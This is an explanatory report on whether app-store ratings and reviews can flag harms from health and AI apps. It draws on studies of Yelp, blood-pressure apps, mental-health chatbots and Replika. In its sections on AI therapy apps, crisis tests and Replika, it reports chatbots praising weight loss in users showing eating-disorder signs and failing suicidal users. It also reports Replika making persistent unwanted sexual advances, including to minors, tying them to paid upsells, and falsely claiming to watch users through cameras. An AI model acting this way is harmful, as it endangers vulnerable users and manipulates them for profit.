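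The clean half of the sample had a less obvious fault. The original team took these inspections in file order, and the file was sorted by restaurant and cuisine, so the same restaurants came up repeatedly. Repeat appearances made up 72% of the clean inspections, compared with the 12% expected from a random sample. A program could therefore get many answers right by recognising a word such as "Chipotle", without any information about hygiene.

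When Altenburger and Ho chose the clean inspections at random, the accuracy of predictions from review text fell from 83% to 69%, slightly below the 71% for inspection history. On the full set of inspections, with clean and dirty restaurants weighted equally, accuracy was 62% for review text and 67% for inspection history, compared with 50% for guessing. When they predicted each restaurant's actual inspection score from its inspection history, cuisine and location, adding the review text made the average error slightly larger.

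This is strong evidence that a department with good inspection records gains little by using Yelp to decide where to send inspectors, but much weaker evidence against the New York project, which was looking for sick customers. An inspection score records the violations an official saw on one day, and a restaurant with a clean kitchen can still serve contaminated oysters. Altenburger and Ho also note that the score may depend heavily on how strict the inspector was.

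Restaurant reviews and health inspections seem barely related. In *Investigating the Association Between Text-Based Indications of Foodborne Illness from Yelp Reviews* (2025), Shaveet, Su and colleagues compared the two across 725 small districts of New York and found a correlation of 0.03. They think reviews and inspections capture different aspects of risk, although they accept that averaging over whole districts could hide a connection at individual restaurants. Reviews can reveal hygiene problems that diners experience directly, such as pests, according to INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026).

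Reviews also seem better at identifying a particular restaurant than at tracking illness across a city. Several common kinds of food poisoning peak in late July in the United States, but *Seasonality Patterns in 311-Reported Foodborne Illness Cases* (Shaveet, Su and colleagues, 2024) found no link between warm weather and reports of foodborne illness in New York's Yelp reviews or 311 complaints for 2022 and 2023.

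In the Seattle data, review text did improve predictions when Altenburger and Ho left out everything else they knew about a restaurant. This is encouraging for AI because few AI apps have anything like a restaurant's inspection history. Reviews might therefore add more information about an obscure, untested companion app than about a restaurant that officials visit every year.

### Better software and the remaining work

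New York's earlier software made some mistakes that a human reader would not. According to Scientific American, it flagged a diner who wrote "hopefully we won't get sick tonight" and missed one who misspelled "diarrhea". Large language models should make fewer such mistakes, and they can follow written instructions without thousands of labelled examples. But in October 2025, New York's daily screening still used a smaller, purpose-built neural network, and Shaveet and colleagues listed a comparison with other language models as future work.

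*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025) examines how useful ChatGPT and similar systems are for tasks such as identifying how six consumer products could fail. ITIF, a Washington think tank, proposes in *CPSC Should Leverage AI to Modernize Product Safety* that software alert the regulator when, for example, complaints about a rash suddenly appear in reviews of a children's toy.

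More accurate software would reduce false alarms, but it would not have stopped the New York pilot from losing most of its promising cases when reviewers did not answer messages. Of the 129 reviews that deserved further investigation, only 27 led to an interview.

Contacting reviewers would probably be harder for AI apps. Yelp let officials write to reviewers privately, whereas a regulator who finds an alarming review in an app store has no obvious way to contact its author. The developer may have a record of the conversation that caused the harm, but can find it only by working out which account belongs to the reviewer. Harrison and colleagues suggested that review sites could show people a link to their local health department's reporting system when they post a review. An app store could show a similar link to anyone whose review describes an injury.

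## The case that ratings measure satisfaction, not safety

Instant Blood Pressure was a $4.99 iPhone app that its maker, AuraLife, sold as a way to estimate blood pressure without a cuff. It was among the best-selling apps in Apple's store for much of the time it was on sale, and people downloaded it 140,000 times. The latest version averaged four stars, and 59% of reviews gave it five. But when doctors tested the app, it gave falsely reassuring readings to about four in five people with high blood pressure.

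According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Consumers Beware* (2018), the same doctors then analysed 261 reviews of the app. Users praised its accuracy in 42% of the reviews and mentioned inaccuracy in only 10%. AuraLife's disclaimer said the app was for recreation, not medical use, but 24 reviewers said they used it medically. Eleven of them were managing treatment for high blood pressure, and one was monitoring blood pressure after a heart transplant. Six reviewers who described themselves as health professionals gave the app an average of 4.2 stars.

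### Why a reassuring error earns good reviews

Suppose 1,000 people use such an app and 300 of them have high blood pressure (an invented figure). At the error rate the doctors found, 240 of them get a falsely normal reading. The app will usually be right about the other 700, who have normal blood pressure, because it tends to give normal readings. Most users therefore get a correct result, and the 240 with falsely normal readings get good news.

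Those 240 people would need to check with a cuff to discover the error, and they bought the app to avoid using one. If one in ten checked, 24 users out of 1,000 would have reason to complain. Many healthy users who checked would find that the app agreed with the cuff, and could sincerely praise its accuracy in a review.

The opposite error would probably get much worse reviews. If the app had told healthy people that their blood pressure was dangerously high, many would have gone to a doctor, learned that they were fine and left angry reviews. False alarms are therefore likely to lower ratings more than false reassurance does, even when false reassurance is more dangerous. A developer who adjusted a health app to raise its rating could make it less safe without intending to.

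Professional advice can correct the mistake. Two reviewers gave the app one star because a nurse or an emergency physician disapproved of it, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine. But eleven others said their doctor or nurse approved of it.

### Star ratings and expert scores

Instant Blood Pressure could be an unusual case. Several research teams have compared ratings with expert assessments of many apps. *Don't judge a book or health app by its cover* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 881 Android health apps that ORCHA, a British company, had assessed. At least two trained reviewers answered about 300 mostly yes-or-no questions on each app. The answers produced scores out of 100 for clinical assurance, data privacy and user experience, and an overall score.

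| Average star rating | Apps | Median overall score | Median clinical score | Median privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to under 2 | 8 | 59 | 48 | 65 |
| 2 to under 3 | 43 | 59 | 47 | 67 |
| 3 to under 4 | 222 | 63.5 | 56 | 65 |
| 4 to 5 | 608 | 60 | 47 | 65 |

The apps with the best ratings scored about the same as those with the worst. Hyzy and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.02 between star ratings and the overall score, on a scale where 1 means the two put the apps in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated and −1 means one order reverses the other. With 881 apps, a true correlation above about 0.05 is unlikely. Ratings and download numbers together explained less than 2% of the variation in any score.

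This result is strong, but it is a little awkward for the sceptics' claim that ratings measure satisfaction, because star ratings were unrelated even to the experts' score for user experience (0.01). Perhaps ORCHA's questions about usability and accessibility miss most of what people like in an app. Ratings were also bunched together, with 69% of the apps at four stars or above, which makes any relationship harder to detect. And the ORCHA score measures compliance with good practice, such as whether a qualified professional helped to develop the app, rather than injuries, so an app with a poor score may never have hurt anyone.

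A second large comparison, using different experts, reached much the same conclusion. *Evidence of User-Expert Gaps in Health App Ratings and Implications for Practice* (de Chantal, Chagnon and colleagues, 2022) compared user and expert ratings for 1,233 store listings from the library of Therappx, a Canadian company that assesses health apps. The expert scores and the number of reviews together explained 2.7% of the variation in star ratings. Apps with better usability and data protection had very slightly higher ratings, apps with more supporting evidence had slightly lower ratings, and clinical quality made no detectable difference. A shortage of reviews can't explain the gap, because even among the most-reviewed quarter of listings, the correlation between user and expert ratings was only 0.14 on Android and 0.06 on iPhones.

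De Chantal and colleagues also named apps on which users and experts strongly disagreed. Blood Pressure Tracker+ had 4.7 stars from 4,200 reviews on iPhones, despite a below-average expert score. The Android app for the Dexcom G6, a glucose sensor for people with diabetes, had only 2.4 stars from 6,000 reviews, but experts rated it well. De Chantal and colleagues describe apps like the Dexcom one as missed opportunities, but its users might have been right. If an alarm fails to sound at night, the person wearing the sensor may find out before an expert using a checklist does.

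Privacy is a clearer case, because users can't see where their data goes. Emily Olsen's article *Study*, for the trade news site MobiHealthNews, describes a *JAMA Network Open* analysis of nearly 580 mental health apps. The analysis found that 44% of the apps shared health information with third parties, and that privacy scores did not correlate with star ratings in either Apple's or Google's store.

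### When users and experts agree

Some smaller studies have found a relationship between user ratings and expert scores. In *Quality Assessment of Smartphone Medication Management Apps in France* (Toïgo, Marc and colleagues, 2024), two trainee family doctors tested 49 free apps that remind people to take their medicine. Among apps with at least 20 user ratings, the correlation between star ratings and the doctors' scores was 0.55 on Google Play, which was statistically significant, and 0.46 on the App Store, which was not.

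A correlation of 0.55 would help a shopper. If both measures followed bell curves, an app with above-average stars would have about a 69% chance of being above average in quality, compared with 50% if stars and quality were unrelated. But the Google Play result comes from only 17 apps, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The French doctors also measured something different from ORCHA, using the Mobile App Rating Scale (MARS), which covers engagement, functionality, appearance and the quality of information. Users can judge most of those, but the scale has no section on privacy or harm. The doctors also gave each app an overall star rating, which correlated closely with their MARS scores (0.93 for iPhone apps and 0.88 for Android apps). The study therefore comes close to comparing how much doctors liked an app with how much users did.

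How informative ratings are about safety probably also depends on the kind of app. Anyone who relies on a medication reminder will soon notice if it doesn't go off, so its ratings should be more informative than those of an app that measures blood pressure.

Other studies fit this explanation only in part. *Mobile Apps for Vaccination Services* found a correlation of 0.47 between store ratings and the researchers' subjective opinion of each app. *Evaluating Characteristics and Quality of Mental Health Apps Available in App Stores* cites earlier reviews in which MARS scores for functionality and appearance tended to match consumer ratings. But *Cognitive Training Mobile Apps for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment* also used MARS and found no significant relationship (correlation −0.33). *Evaluation of Mobile Intermittent Fasting Applications in Chinese App Stores* used a similar scale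 and found none either. Ratings sometimes reflect qualities that users can see, but the larger studies give no reason to think they reflect clinical quality.

### AI therapy apps

Most of these health apps were not chatbots. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested five AI products for mental health between January and April 2026. Its researchers posed as young people aged 8 to 15 and had more than 3,100 exchanges with the products, covering 13 conditions such as depression, eating disorders and psychosis. Psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts.

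Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) rates the consumer version of Wysa, a penguin chatbot with more than six million users, as an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers. In one test, a user told Wysa about vomiting to feel better and about red marks on their knuckles, a sign of repeated self-induced vomiting. Wysa offered breathing exercises and didn't suggest seeing a doctor. In another test, it congratulated a user on losing weight after the user had shown several signs of an eating disorder.

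Two products that schools provide to students did much better. Alongside was rated "Low" risk and Sonar "Minimal". Common Sense Media attributes this mainly to the people involved. When testers simulated a crisis, a staff member contacted the child's guardian and the school within 15 minutes. Alongside's software still made at least one serious mistake, labelling a disclosure of suicidal thoughts as no risk. The other two apps, Youper and Earkick, disappeared from app stores during or just after testing, so Common Sense Media did not publish their full results.

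Wysa had excellent store ratings at the time, but it had also done well with some other experts. Mental Health America's *Wysa App* page lists an ORCHA score of 92%, with 100% for clinical assurance. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (2026) gave Wysa the highest score of the AI apps it assessed, though that was only 40 out of 65, or "Adequate". Wysa's store ratings are therefore consistent with its ORCHA score but not with Common Sense Media's verdict, so whether users and experts seem to agree depends on which expert assessment a researcher uses.

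The conversation test seems the better guide to what happens when a vulnerable teenager uses the app, since a product can have good policies and still respond badly. Some of the evidence developers submit to expert assessors is also based on users' approval. Zych, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality and Characteristics of Digital Mental Health Apps*, examined ORCHA's data on 436 apps, excluding chatbots, and found that the most common evidence was an indication that users accepted the app or benefited from it. About 68% of apps had this kind of evidence, and 14% had an observational study.

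### Companion chatbots in a crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how six chatbot products respond to suicidal users. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, had a language model play six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were each either thinking about suicide or planning it. A second model checked the chatbots' replies in 960 conversations of 20 turns each for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan or taking the place of professional care.

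At least five instances of harmful behaviour occurred in 85% to 92.5% of conversations with the companion app Character.AI, depending on the character it was playing, and in 76.7% of those with Replika, another companion app. Among general-purpose chatbots, the figure was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm, but a single OpenAI model judged the conversations, so its judgments may have been biased towards some products. Such bias seems unlikely to explain differences this large.

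The companion apps could be warm and dangerous in the same conversation. They often listened without judgment to people who were thinking about suicide, but referred them to crisis help far less often than the general-purpose chatbots did. A user in distress can easily tell whether a chatbot is sympathetic and may give it five stars for that, but might not notice that it never mentioned a crisis line.

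Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the store ratings of AI therapy or companion apps with independent safety tests of the same apps, so the table below is only an illustration. Character.AI's Google rating comes directly from Google Play's *Character AI* page. The other figures come from sites that copy store data: AppGoblin's *Wysa*, AppWisp's *Wysa*, App Pricing Lab's *Character AI* and App Pricing Lab's *Replika*.

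| App | Safety test result | App Store rating | Google Play rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wysa | "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers | 4.85 (February 2026) | 4.6 (April 2026) |
| Replika | Five or more harmful behaviours in 76.7% of crisis conversations | – | 4.3 (March 2026) |
| Character.AI | Five or more harmful behaviours in 85–92.5% of crisis conversations | 4.5 (May 2026) | 2.2 (May 2026) |

The table shows that an app can have a high rating and still do very badly in safety tests. Of the roughly 24,000 people who rated Wysa on the App Store, only about 200 gave it one star. The table can't show whether safer apps get higher ratings, because all three apps did badly in the tests.

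Many of the satisfied users may have good reasons, but an app that comforts thousands of people can still endanger a few. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) cites research in which 3% of Replika users reported that their suicidal thoughts had stopped. It also cites a study of 29 commercially available chatbots in which none responded adequately to a crisis.

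Character.AI had 4.5 stars on the Apple App Store and 2.2 on Google Play in the same month. Google gives more weight to recent ratings, which may explain part of the gap. The lower rating was poor evidence of a safety problem, because all three reviews displayed on Google Play complained about advertisements. On the App Store, some reviewers objected to age checks and chat time limits, though one accepted that the changes were probably for safety. Safety measures can therefore annoy users, which may lower an app's rating.

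Star ratings don't always measure satisfaction either. Another reviewer on the same page complained about waiting more than two hours to use Character.AI, in a review titled "making this 5 stars so people will see it".

Ratings also differ little between general-purpose chatbots. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compared reviews of six apps, including ChatGPT and Claude, and found that the app being reviewed explained about 4% of the variation in star ratings. Most of the variation was among users of the same app.

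### Looking past the average

People who want to use reviews for early warning can accept most of this evidence, because they plan to read the text. About 26 of the 261 reviews of Instant Blood Pressure mentioned inaccuracy, which is a lot for an app whose only purpose is measurement. Anyone who read them could have checked the app against a blood pressure cuff. But about 110 reviews praised its accuracy, so a reader who counted opinions would have concluded that it worked. The text was useful only to readers who asked how each reviewer had judged the app's accuracy.

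Reviews of Wysa also contain information that its average rating doesn't show. *User perceptions and experiences of an AI-driven conversational agent* analysed 159 Google Play reviews and found that the AI's limitations were one of seven main themes. In a review on Wysa's Apple App Store page, *Selfcare for mood and wellness*, a user says they were crying and told the chatbot about an awful day, and it replied that it was glad the day was going well. The user still recommended the app. The chatbot's reply is a mild version of the failure to recognise distress that Common Sense Media found, and anyone who read only negative reviews would have missed it.

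The more serious failures would be much harder to find through user feedback. A teenager with an eating disorder who is congratulated on losing weight may be delighted, and could not report the problem until they recognised the illness. Common Sense Media's testers knew what Wysa had missed because they had planted the signs themselves.

The studies also compare different apps at roughly the same point in time, so they don't test whether a sudden fall in one app's rating can reveal a faulty update. It might if users notice the fault. But an app's rating could fall just as sharply after it introduced age checks, and only the text of the reviews would show which change caused the fall.

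## What reviews of AI apps have revealed

From 2017, people complained in Google Play reviews that the companion chatbot Replika made sexual advances they didn't want. Some had told it to stop, and some said they were children. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, identified 800 such reviews. This is probably the clearest example so far of users publicly describing an AI product's harm for years before a regulator acted.

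### Five years of complaints about Replika

The researchers started with 154,315 English-language reviews posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short reviews, and those longer than about 68 words, to save money on the analysis. They used software that judges the tone of a text to keep only negative reviews. That left 35,105, which was too many to read, so they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether each one complained about sexual harassment by the app. In a test, GPT-4 agreed with human readers slightly more often, but it cost much more. GPT-3.5 picked out 1,040 reviews, and human readers rejected 240 of them as false alarms.

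The remaining 800 make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all the reviews. The true number is probably higher, because nobody read the roughly 34,000 negative reviews that the model did not flag, apart from a test sample of 500. The method would also have missed anyone who mentioned an unwelcome advance in an otherwise positive review, or who described one at length.

Namvarpour and colleagues counted any unwelcome sexual behaviour that left a person feeling offended, humiliated or intimidated, so the accounts vary in seriousness. In 177 reviews, the chatbot persisted with inappropriate behaviour, often after the user had objected. In 106, it sent sexual photos or asked the user for pictures. In 93, users complained that its flirting led to an offer of a paid subscription, for example to see a blurred photo. One reviewer reported panic attacks and sleepless nights. In 21 reviews,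 the writers said they were minors. Another 317 reviews were too short to show exactly what had happened.

Some users had already tried the app's own controls, and 85 reviews described safety measures that failed. One user chose a "brother" relationship to prevent flirting, but the chatbot flirted anyway. Another kept downvoting its advances, with no effect. For these users, a public review was a second attempt to report the problem after in-product feedback failed.

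| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Replika launches, and the first complaints of sexual harassment appear on Google Play |
| March to June 2020 | Replika starts using the language model GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and complaints increase |
| By August 2021 | Replika uses its own version of GPT-2 |
| About September 2022 | Replika's characters start sending selfies, including erotic ones from female characters, and complaints surge |
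| December 2022 | Male characters start sending erotic selfies too, and complaints peak at 2.97% of the month's reviews |
| Early 2023 | News outlets cover the problem, Italy's data protection authority bars Replika from using Italians' personal data, and the company restricts sexual features |
| October 2025 | The Replika study appears at an academic conference |

(The paper's text puts the peak in December 2023, but its data end two months earlier, and its own timeline puts the peak in December 2022.)

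The restrictions came more than five years after the first complaints. The Italian authority cited risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people, both of which reviewers had been describing. The study documented the harm in detail, but it came more than two years after the restrictions, too late to warn anyone.

The timing is good evidence that the reviews reflected the chatbot's behavior. Complaints peaked just before the news coverage, so the coverage can't have caused the peak. They also rose when the company added erotic selfies and fell after it restricted sexual features. The link to the 2020 language model changes is weaker because many new people also started using Replika during the pandemic.

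A careful reader could have noticed the problem much sooner. The 800 complaints average about 11 a month, out of roughly 2,100 reviews. A search for words such as "sexual" or "nudes" would probably have found many of them even in 2017. At the peak, the share of complaints was nearly six times its long-run average, which would stand out to anyone comparing the app's recent reviews with its earlier ones.

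The study doesn't show whether Luka, the company that makes Replika, read these reviews. If it did, it may have had mixed feelings about them, since the behaviour that upset some users was also a way of selling subscriptions. Many other Replika users were unhappy when the company removed erotic role-play.

### Price, bugs and blocked prompts

Studies of many apps have found a much smaller share of complaints about harm. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025) sorted 1,035,342 Google Play reviews of 171 apps by topic. The study used a language model to find the ten main topics in each app category, such as photography or education, and then assign one to each review. The researchers tried several versions of this method and checked 4,353 labels by hand. The best version was right 91% of the time.

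Of the reviews, 14% were about price and payment, 12% about technical faults, 2% about content rules and censorship, and 1% about emotional connection. The last two figures do not measure harm. Reviews about emotional connection averaged 4.8 stars, and most described comfort or company. In a sample of about 100 of them, 6% raised worries such as addiction or withdrawal from real life. If the same share applies to the whole topic, about 880 reviews raised such worries, or fewer than one in a thousand of all reviews, but the small sample makes this estimate very rough.

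Reviewers complained far more often that safeguards got in their way than that safeguards failed. In a sample of reviews about content rules, 29% said filters blocked harmless requests, and 23% objected that censorship stopped users from creating mature or violent stories. Only 6% said filters let inappropriate material through. A company that went by the number of complaints would loosen its filters, even if the 6% were describing the more serious problem.

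Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *What Users Value and Critique*, collected 3.9 million reviews of 292 apps with AI features and narrowed them to 894,000 that discussed those features. A language model summarised each opinion in at most three words, and other software grouped the negative summaries into 15 topics, none of which was about safety. The most common topic was faulty scanning, for example when an app couldn't read a photographed maths problem. It came up in about 7% of the reviews, compared with 3.6% for price and access and 2.2% for censorship.

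That result is weak evidence that the reviews contained no reports of harm, because a three-word summary can omit important details. A review saying that a chatbot recommended twice the right dose of a medicine might be summarized as "wrong answer" and grouped with a complaint about a quiz question. The software also had to fit about 98,000 different negative summaries into 15 groups, so a rare complaint could not form its own group. The choice of apps further weakens the evidence, since productivity apps supplied 29% of the reviews and health and fitness apps only 0.4%.

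### Searching for rare complaints

In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) searched 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps for reports of false or nonsensical output. Their software picked out 20,000 candidates, and they read 1,000 of them. They estimate that about 1.75% of the reviews flagged as relevant to AI errors contained such reports. If that share holds for all 20,000 candidates, the search found about 350 reports, or roughly one in every 8,600 reviews.

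Factual errors made up 38% of the reports, nonsensical or irrelevant output 25%, and invented information 15%. The reports include only errors that somebody noticed, so the low count can't show that false statements are rare.

The search was also inefficient. Fewer than one in 50 of these candidates turned out to be relevant, whereas more than half of the Yelp reviews that New York's software flagged did describe food poisoning. People describe food poisoning with a fairly small set of words, but they complain about wrong answers in many different ways, and often use the same words to complain about a disappointing picture or a misheard voice command.

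In *Analysing User Reviews to Identify User Concerns Around Permissions in AI Apps*, Shah, Ullah and colleagues (2026) analysed 16.1 million reviews, using a broad definition of AI apps that includes many finance, photography and communication apps. Their software identified 20,622 reviews about security or privacy (0.13% of the total) and 6,532 about permissions, such as an app's access to contacts or location. Some reviewers said an app had asked for passwords or card details, and in one group of 142 reviews, users called for Google to remove the app.

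These counts depend heavily on the software. To get training examples, Shah and colleagues had GPT-4 write 550 imaginary security complaints and then found 6,187 real reviews that closely resembled them. A program trained on those reviews found more than three times as many in the same data.

They tested that program on only 100 reviews, half of them about security. It recognised 81% of the security reviews, but its scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the others. At that rate, it would have raised over three million false alarms in the full set. It flagged only about 20,000 reviews there, so its false alarm rate must have been much lower, but the test can't show how much lower. Even one false alarm per thousand reviews would produce about 16,000, most of the reviews it flagged.

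| Subject of the review | Apps | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Price and payment | 171 generative AI apps | 14% |
| Technical faults | 171 generative AI apps | 12% |
| Content rules and censorship | 171 generative AI apps | 2% |
| Unwanted sexual behaviour | Replika | 0.5% |
| Security and privacy | AI apps of many kinds | 0.13% |
| Addiction and isolation | 171 generative AI apps | about 0.1% |
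| False or nonsensical output | 90 AI apps | about 0.01% |

The researchers selected and counted reviews in different ways, so small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones are probably real. Reviews about price were nearly 30 times as common as reviews about the most frequent harm in the table, even though the figure for that harm comes from an app with a notorious problem. A small share can still be a lot of evidence, since 0.1% of a million reviews is a thousand accounts, far more than a regulator would need to justify an inquiry.

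### Attachment to mental health chatbots

One study seems to have found much higher rates of harm. Rahman and Chaudhry (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps*, analysed 65,948 reviews of five chatbots, including Wysa and Woebot. They linked 17.2% of the reviews to privacy, 8.3% to emotional dependency and 5.3% to safety.

These figures come from software that sorted the reviews into 35 groups according to the words they shared. A second program then matched each group's typical words to an ethical principle. It matched a group with words such as "chat", "bot", "response" and "friendly" to emotional dependency, so a review that simply praised a friendly chatbot could have counted towards the 8.3%. It matched another group, with words such as "free", "pay" and "subscription", to human well-being. The percentages therefore don't count people who reported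 harm, and they are a poor guide to how many users had become dependent on an app or felt unsafe.

Closer reading of fewer reviews has been more informative. Rahman and Chaudhry describe an earlier study by Haque and Rubya, who examined 6,245 reviews of ten mental health chatbots. Users liked being able to talk at any time without being judged. But the study found that people could become so attached to a chatbot that they preferred it to friends and family, and Haque and Rubya warned that a chatbot might not give enough help in a crisis.

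AlMulla and colleagues found similar worries about attachment in reviews of general entertainment apps. Early reviewers mostly wrote about the novelty of talking to an AI, while later ones were more likely to mention relying on it or struggling to stop. The problem is more credible because two groups of researchers found it in different apps. The delay may be unavoidable, since a habit takes time to form and users can't report it before then.

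Findings may also depend on the app store. For 59 apps available in both stores, reviews about emotional connection averaged 4.7 stars on Google Play but 3.8 on Apple's App Store, where people wrote more often about addiction and damage to mental health. Reviewers mentioned bias in AI-generated content, such as gender or ethnic bias, often enough for it to form its own topic on the App Store but not on Google Play. Most studies of AI app reviews use Google Play alone, so they may underestimate these problems.

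### The harms researchers look for

Sorathiya and Ginde (2026), in *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews*, surveyed 37 studies of apps of all kinds, most of which were not AI products. Many of the studies covered several concerns:

- Privacy and security (23 studies): secret tracking, data sharing without consent, malware and hacked accounts.
- Accessibility (16 studies): text that is too small, poor contrast and apps that don't work with screen readers.
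- Transparency and fairness (13 studies): hidden fees, misleading subscriptions and biased treatment.
- Accountability and safety (7 studies): unhelpful customer support, harassment, dangerous medical misinformation and communities that encourage self-harm.

Physical and psychological harm belongs in the last group, which researchers have studied least. Many of the safety complaints were about other people, such as abusive members of an app's community, rather than anything the software had produced.

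The list counts studies, not reviews, so it doesn't show that users rarely report such harm. Sorathiya and Ginde think researchers have concentrated on the concerns that are easiest to measure. About half of the studies selected reviews using keywords, and a search for "location" or "permission" won't find a review about a chatbot that congratulates someone with an eating disorder on losing weight. All but four of the studies used only reviews in English.

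The Replika study also had the advantage of a known problem to look for. Journalists had already reported the harassment, so the researchers could ask GPT-3.5 a precise question about it. Their results show that the reviews contained evidence of harassment in 2017, but not that anyone would have thought to search for it then.

Early warning is harder because nobody knows in advance what the harm will be. Targeted searches find only harms that somebody has thought of, and sorting reviews into their main topics finds only common ones, so both methods can miss a harm that is new and rare. One alternative would be to ask a language model whether each review describes any kind of injury, distress or danger, and have people read every review it flags. Such a broad question would probably produce more false alarms than the Replika search, where they made up 23% of flagged reviews, but a large company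 could easily afford to check them.

### From reviews to users

None of these researchers could check what had happened to the reviewers, because a store review rarely includes the conversation it describes. Some reviewers were clearly wrong about the cause. Replika told several people that it was watching them through their cameras, a claim Namvarpour and colleagues think it probably made up. A few reviewers concluded that Replika's employees were spying on them. An investigator looking into that accusation might have found no spying and closed the case, even though the chatbot was frightening people by claiming to watch them.

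Even so, the Replika complaints are very unlikely to have all been mistaken or invented. Over several years, many people independently described the same unusual details, such as a blurred sexual photo followed by a request for payment. The company's advertisements, still active in 2024, promoted flirting and provocative selfies. Reviews like these can establish that a harm exists, what it is like and which features are involved.

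The 800 reviews can't establish how common harassment is on Replika, because nobody knows what share of harassed users wrote one. Replika had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. The reviews could represent 8,000 harassed users if one in ten wrote a review, or 800,000 if one in a thousand did.

Replika's figures also show that a lack of harassment complaints is weak evidence that a new app is safe. If a companion app harassed its users as Replika did, and the same 0.5% of reviews mentioned it, there would be about a 60% chance that its first 100 reviews contained no such complaint, and about a 7% chance that its first 500 contained none.

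## Who writes reviews and who stays silent

The star ratings of most products follow a similar pattern, with many fives, some ones and few in between. Researchers call this pattern J-shaped because a bar chart of the ratings dips after the ones and then climbs steeply. Two selection biases help produce it. Purchasing bias arises because people get products they expect to like, so many of those who would have hated a product never rate it. Extremity bias arises because people with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews. Someone who finds a chatbot wonderful or disgraceful has more reason to review it than someone who finds it adequate.

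### From opinions to an average rating

Suppose 10,000 people hear about an AI app. If they all tried it, their average rating would be three stars. In fact, most of those who would like it get it, and most of the others don't. Among users, 10% of those with one-star or five-star opinions write a review, compared with 1% or 2% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Stars they would give | Everyone who heard of the app | Users | Reviewers |
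|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 400 | 8 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 12 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 28 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 80 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **3.55** | **3.95** |

The store displays an average rating of nearly four stars, although the average user would give about three and a half. People who would give one or five stars make up a quarter of users but two-thirds of reviewers.

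Purchasing bias normally raises the average, but extremity bias can move it either way. If 40% of users with one-star opinions wrote a review, the displayed average would fall to 3.1, below the average user's opinion. Purchasing bias matters most to shoppers who aren't like the typical buyer. Extremity bias is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what is happening to existing users.

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, gave a randomly chosen music CD to 66 students and asked them all to rate it. Sixty did, giving it an average of 3.12 stars, and about 10% of them chose one or five. On Amazon, the same CD averaged 3.54 stars, and more than 60% of its ratings were ones or fives. The students hadn't chosen the CD, and nearly all of them rated it, so the experiment shows the combined effect of who buys a product and who chooses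 to rate it, but not how much each contributed.

In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that most reviews on most platforms were polarised. The degree of polarisation varied with how selective people were about what they reviewed. Their surveys and experiments also confirmed that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write reviews, which makes the reviews less informative.

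The reason is less settled. The usual explanation is that people get more out of sharing an extreme opinion. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, suggest instead that people with moderate experiences forget or lose interest sooner. In their model, a customer writes a review in each period with probability r, and a customer who doesn't write drops out for good with probability φ. The share of customers who ever write is:

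**r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − φ))**

If customers who are still considering a review have a 2% chance of writing one in each period, about 17% eventually write when a tenth stop considering it each period, but only 4% do when half stop. Brandes and colleagues tested the idea by having a European travel site send reminders at different times after a holiday. Customers who had received a reminder wrote about 10% fewer extreme reviews than those still waiting for one, which fits the theory that reminders bring back people with moderate opinions. Dropping out is probably a serious problem for detecting AI harms that take months to appear, because by then most users will have stopped thinking about reviewing the app.

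### What happened when a hotel group asked

Public reviews can't show what silent customers thought. To learn what they thought, Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, used a hotel group's private satisfaction survey of 389,789 guests. The group also asked a random quarter of them to post a public review.

Among guests the hotel group didn't ask for a review, the very dissatisfied (those who privately scored their stay four or less out of ten) made up 5% of guests but 10% of reviewers. Karaman's estimates imply that about 1.5% of guests who gave the lowest private score posted a review without being asked, compared with 0.2% of those who gave a seven. When the hotel group did ask, the figures were about 59% and 37%. Rates that high are unusual, and Karaman thinks it helped that these guests had just agreed to fill in a survey.

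Asking hotel guests for reviews made the mix of ratings more like the guests' real opinions but left the average just as inflated. A typical hotel's private average was 4.41 out of five. In Karaman's simulation, its public average would be 4.51 if it asked every guest and 4.49 if it asked none, because very happy guests are both numerous and keen to write. For safety, the average matters less than the number of bad experiences reported, and by these estimates asking produced about 40 times as many reviews from the unhappiest guests.

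Unprompted reviewers also softened their criticism. They saw the hotel's existing ratings as they wrote, and 40% of those who had privately given it two out of ten publicly gave it more than one star, the equivalent score. Among guests who responded to the hotel's request and didn't see other ratings, only 4% did.

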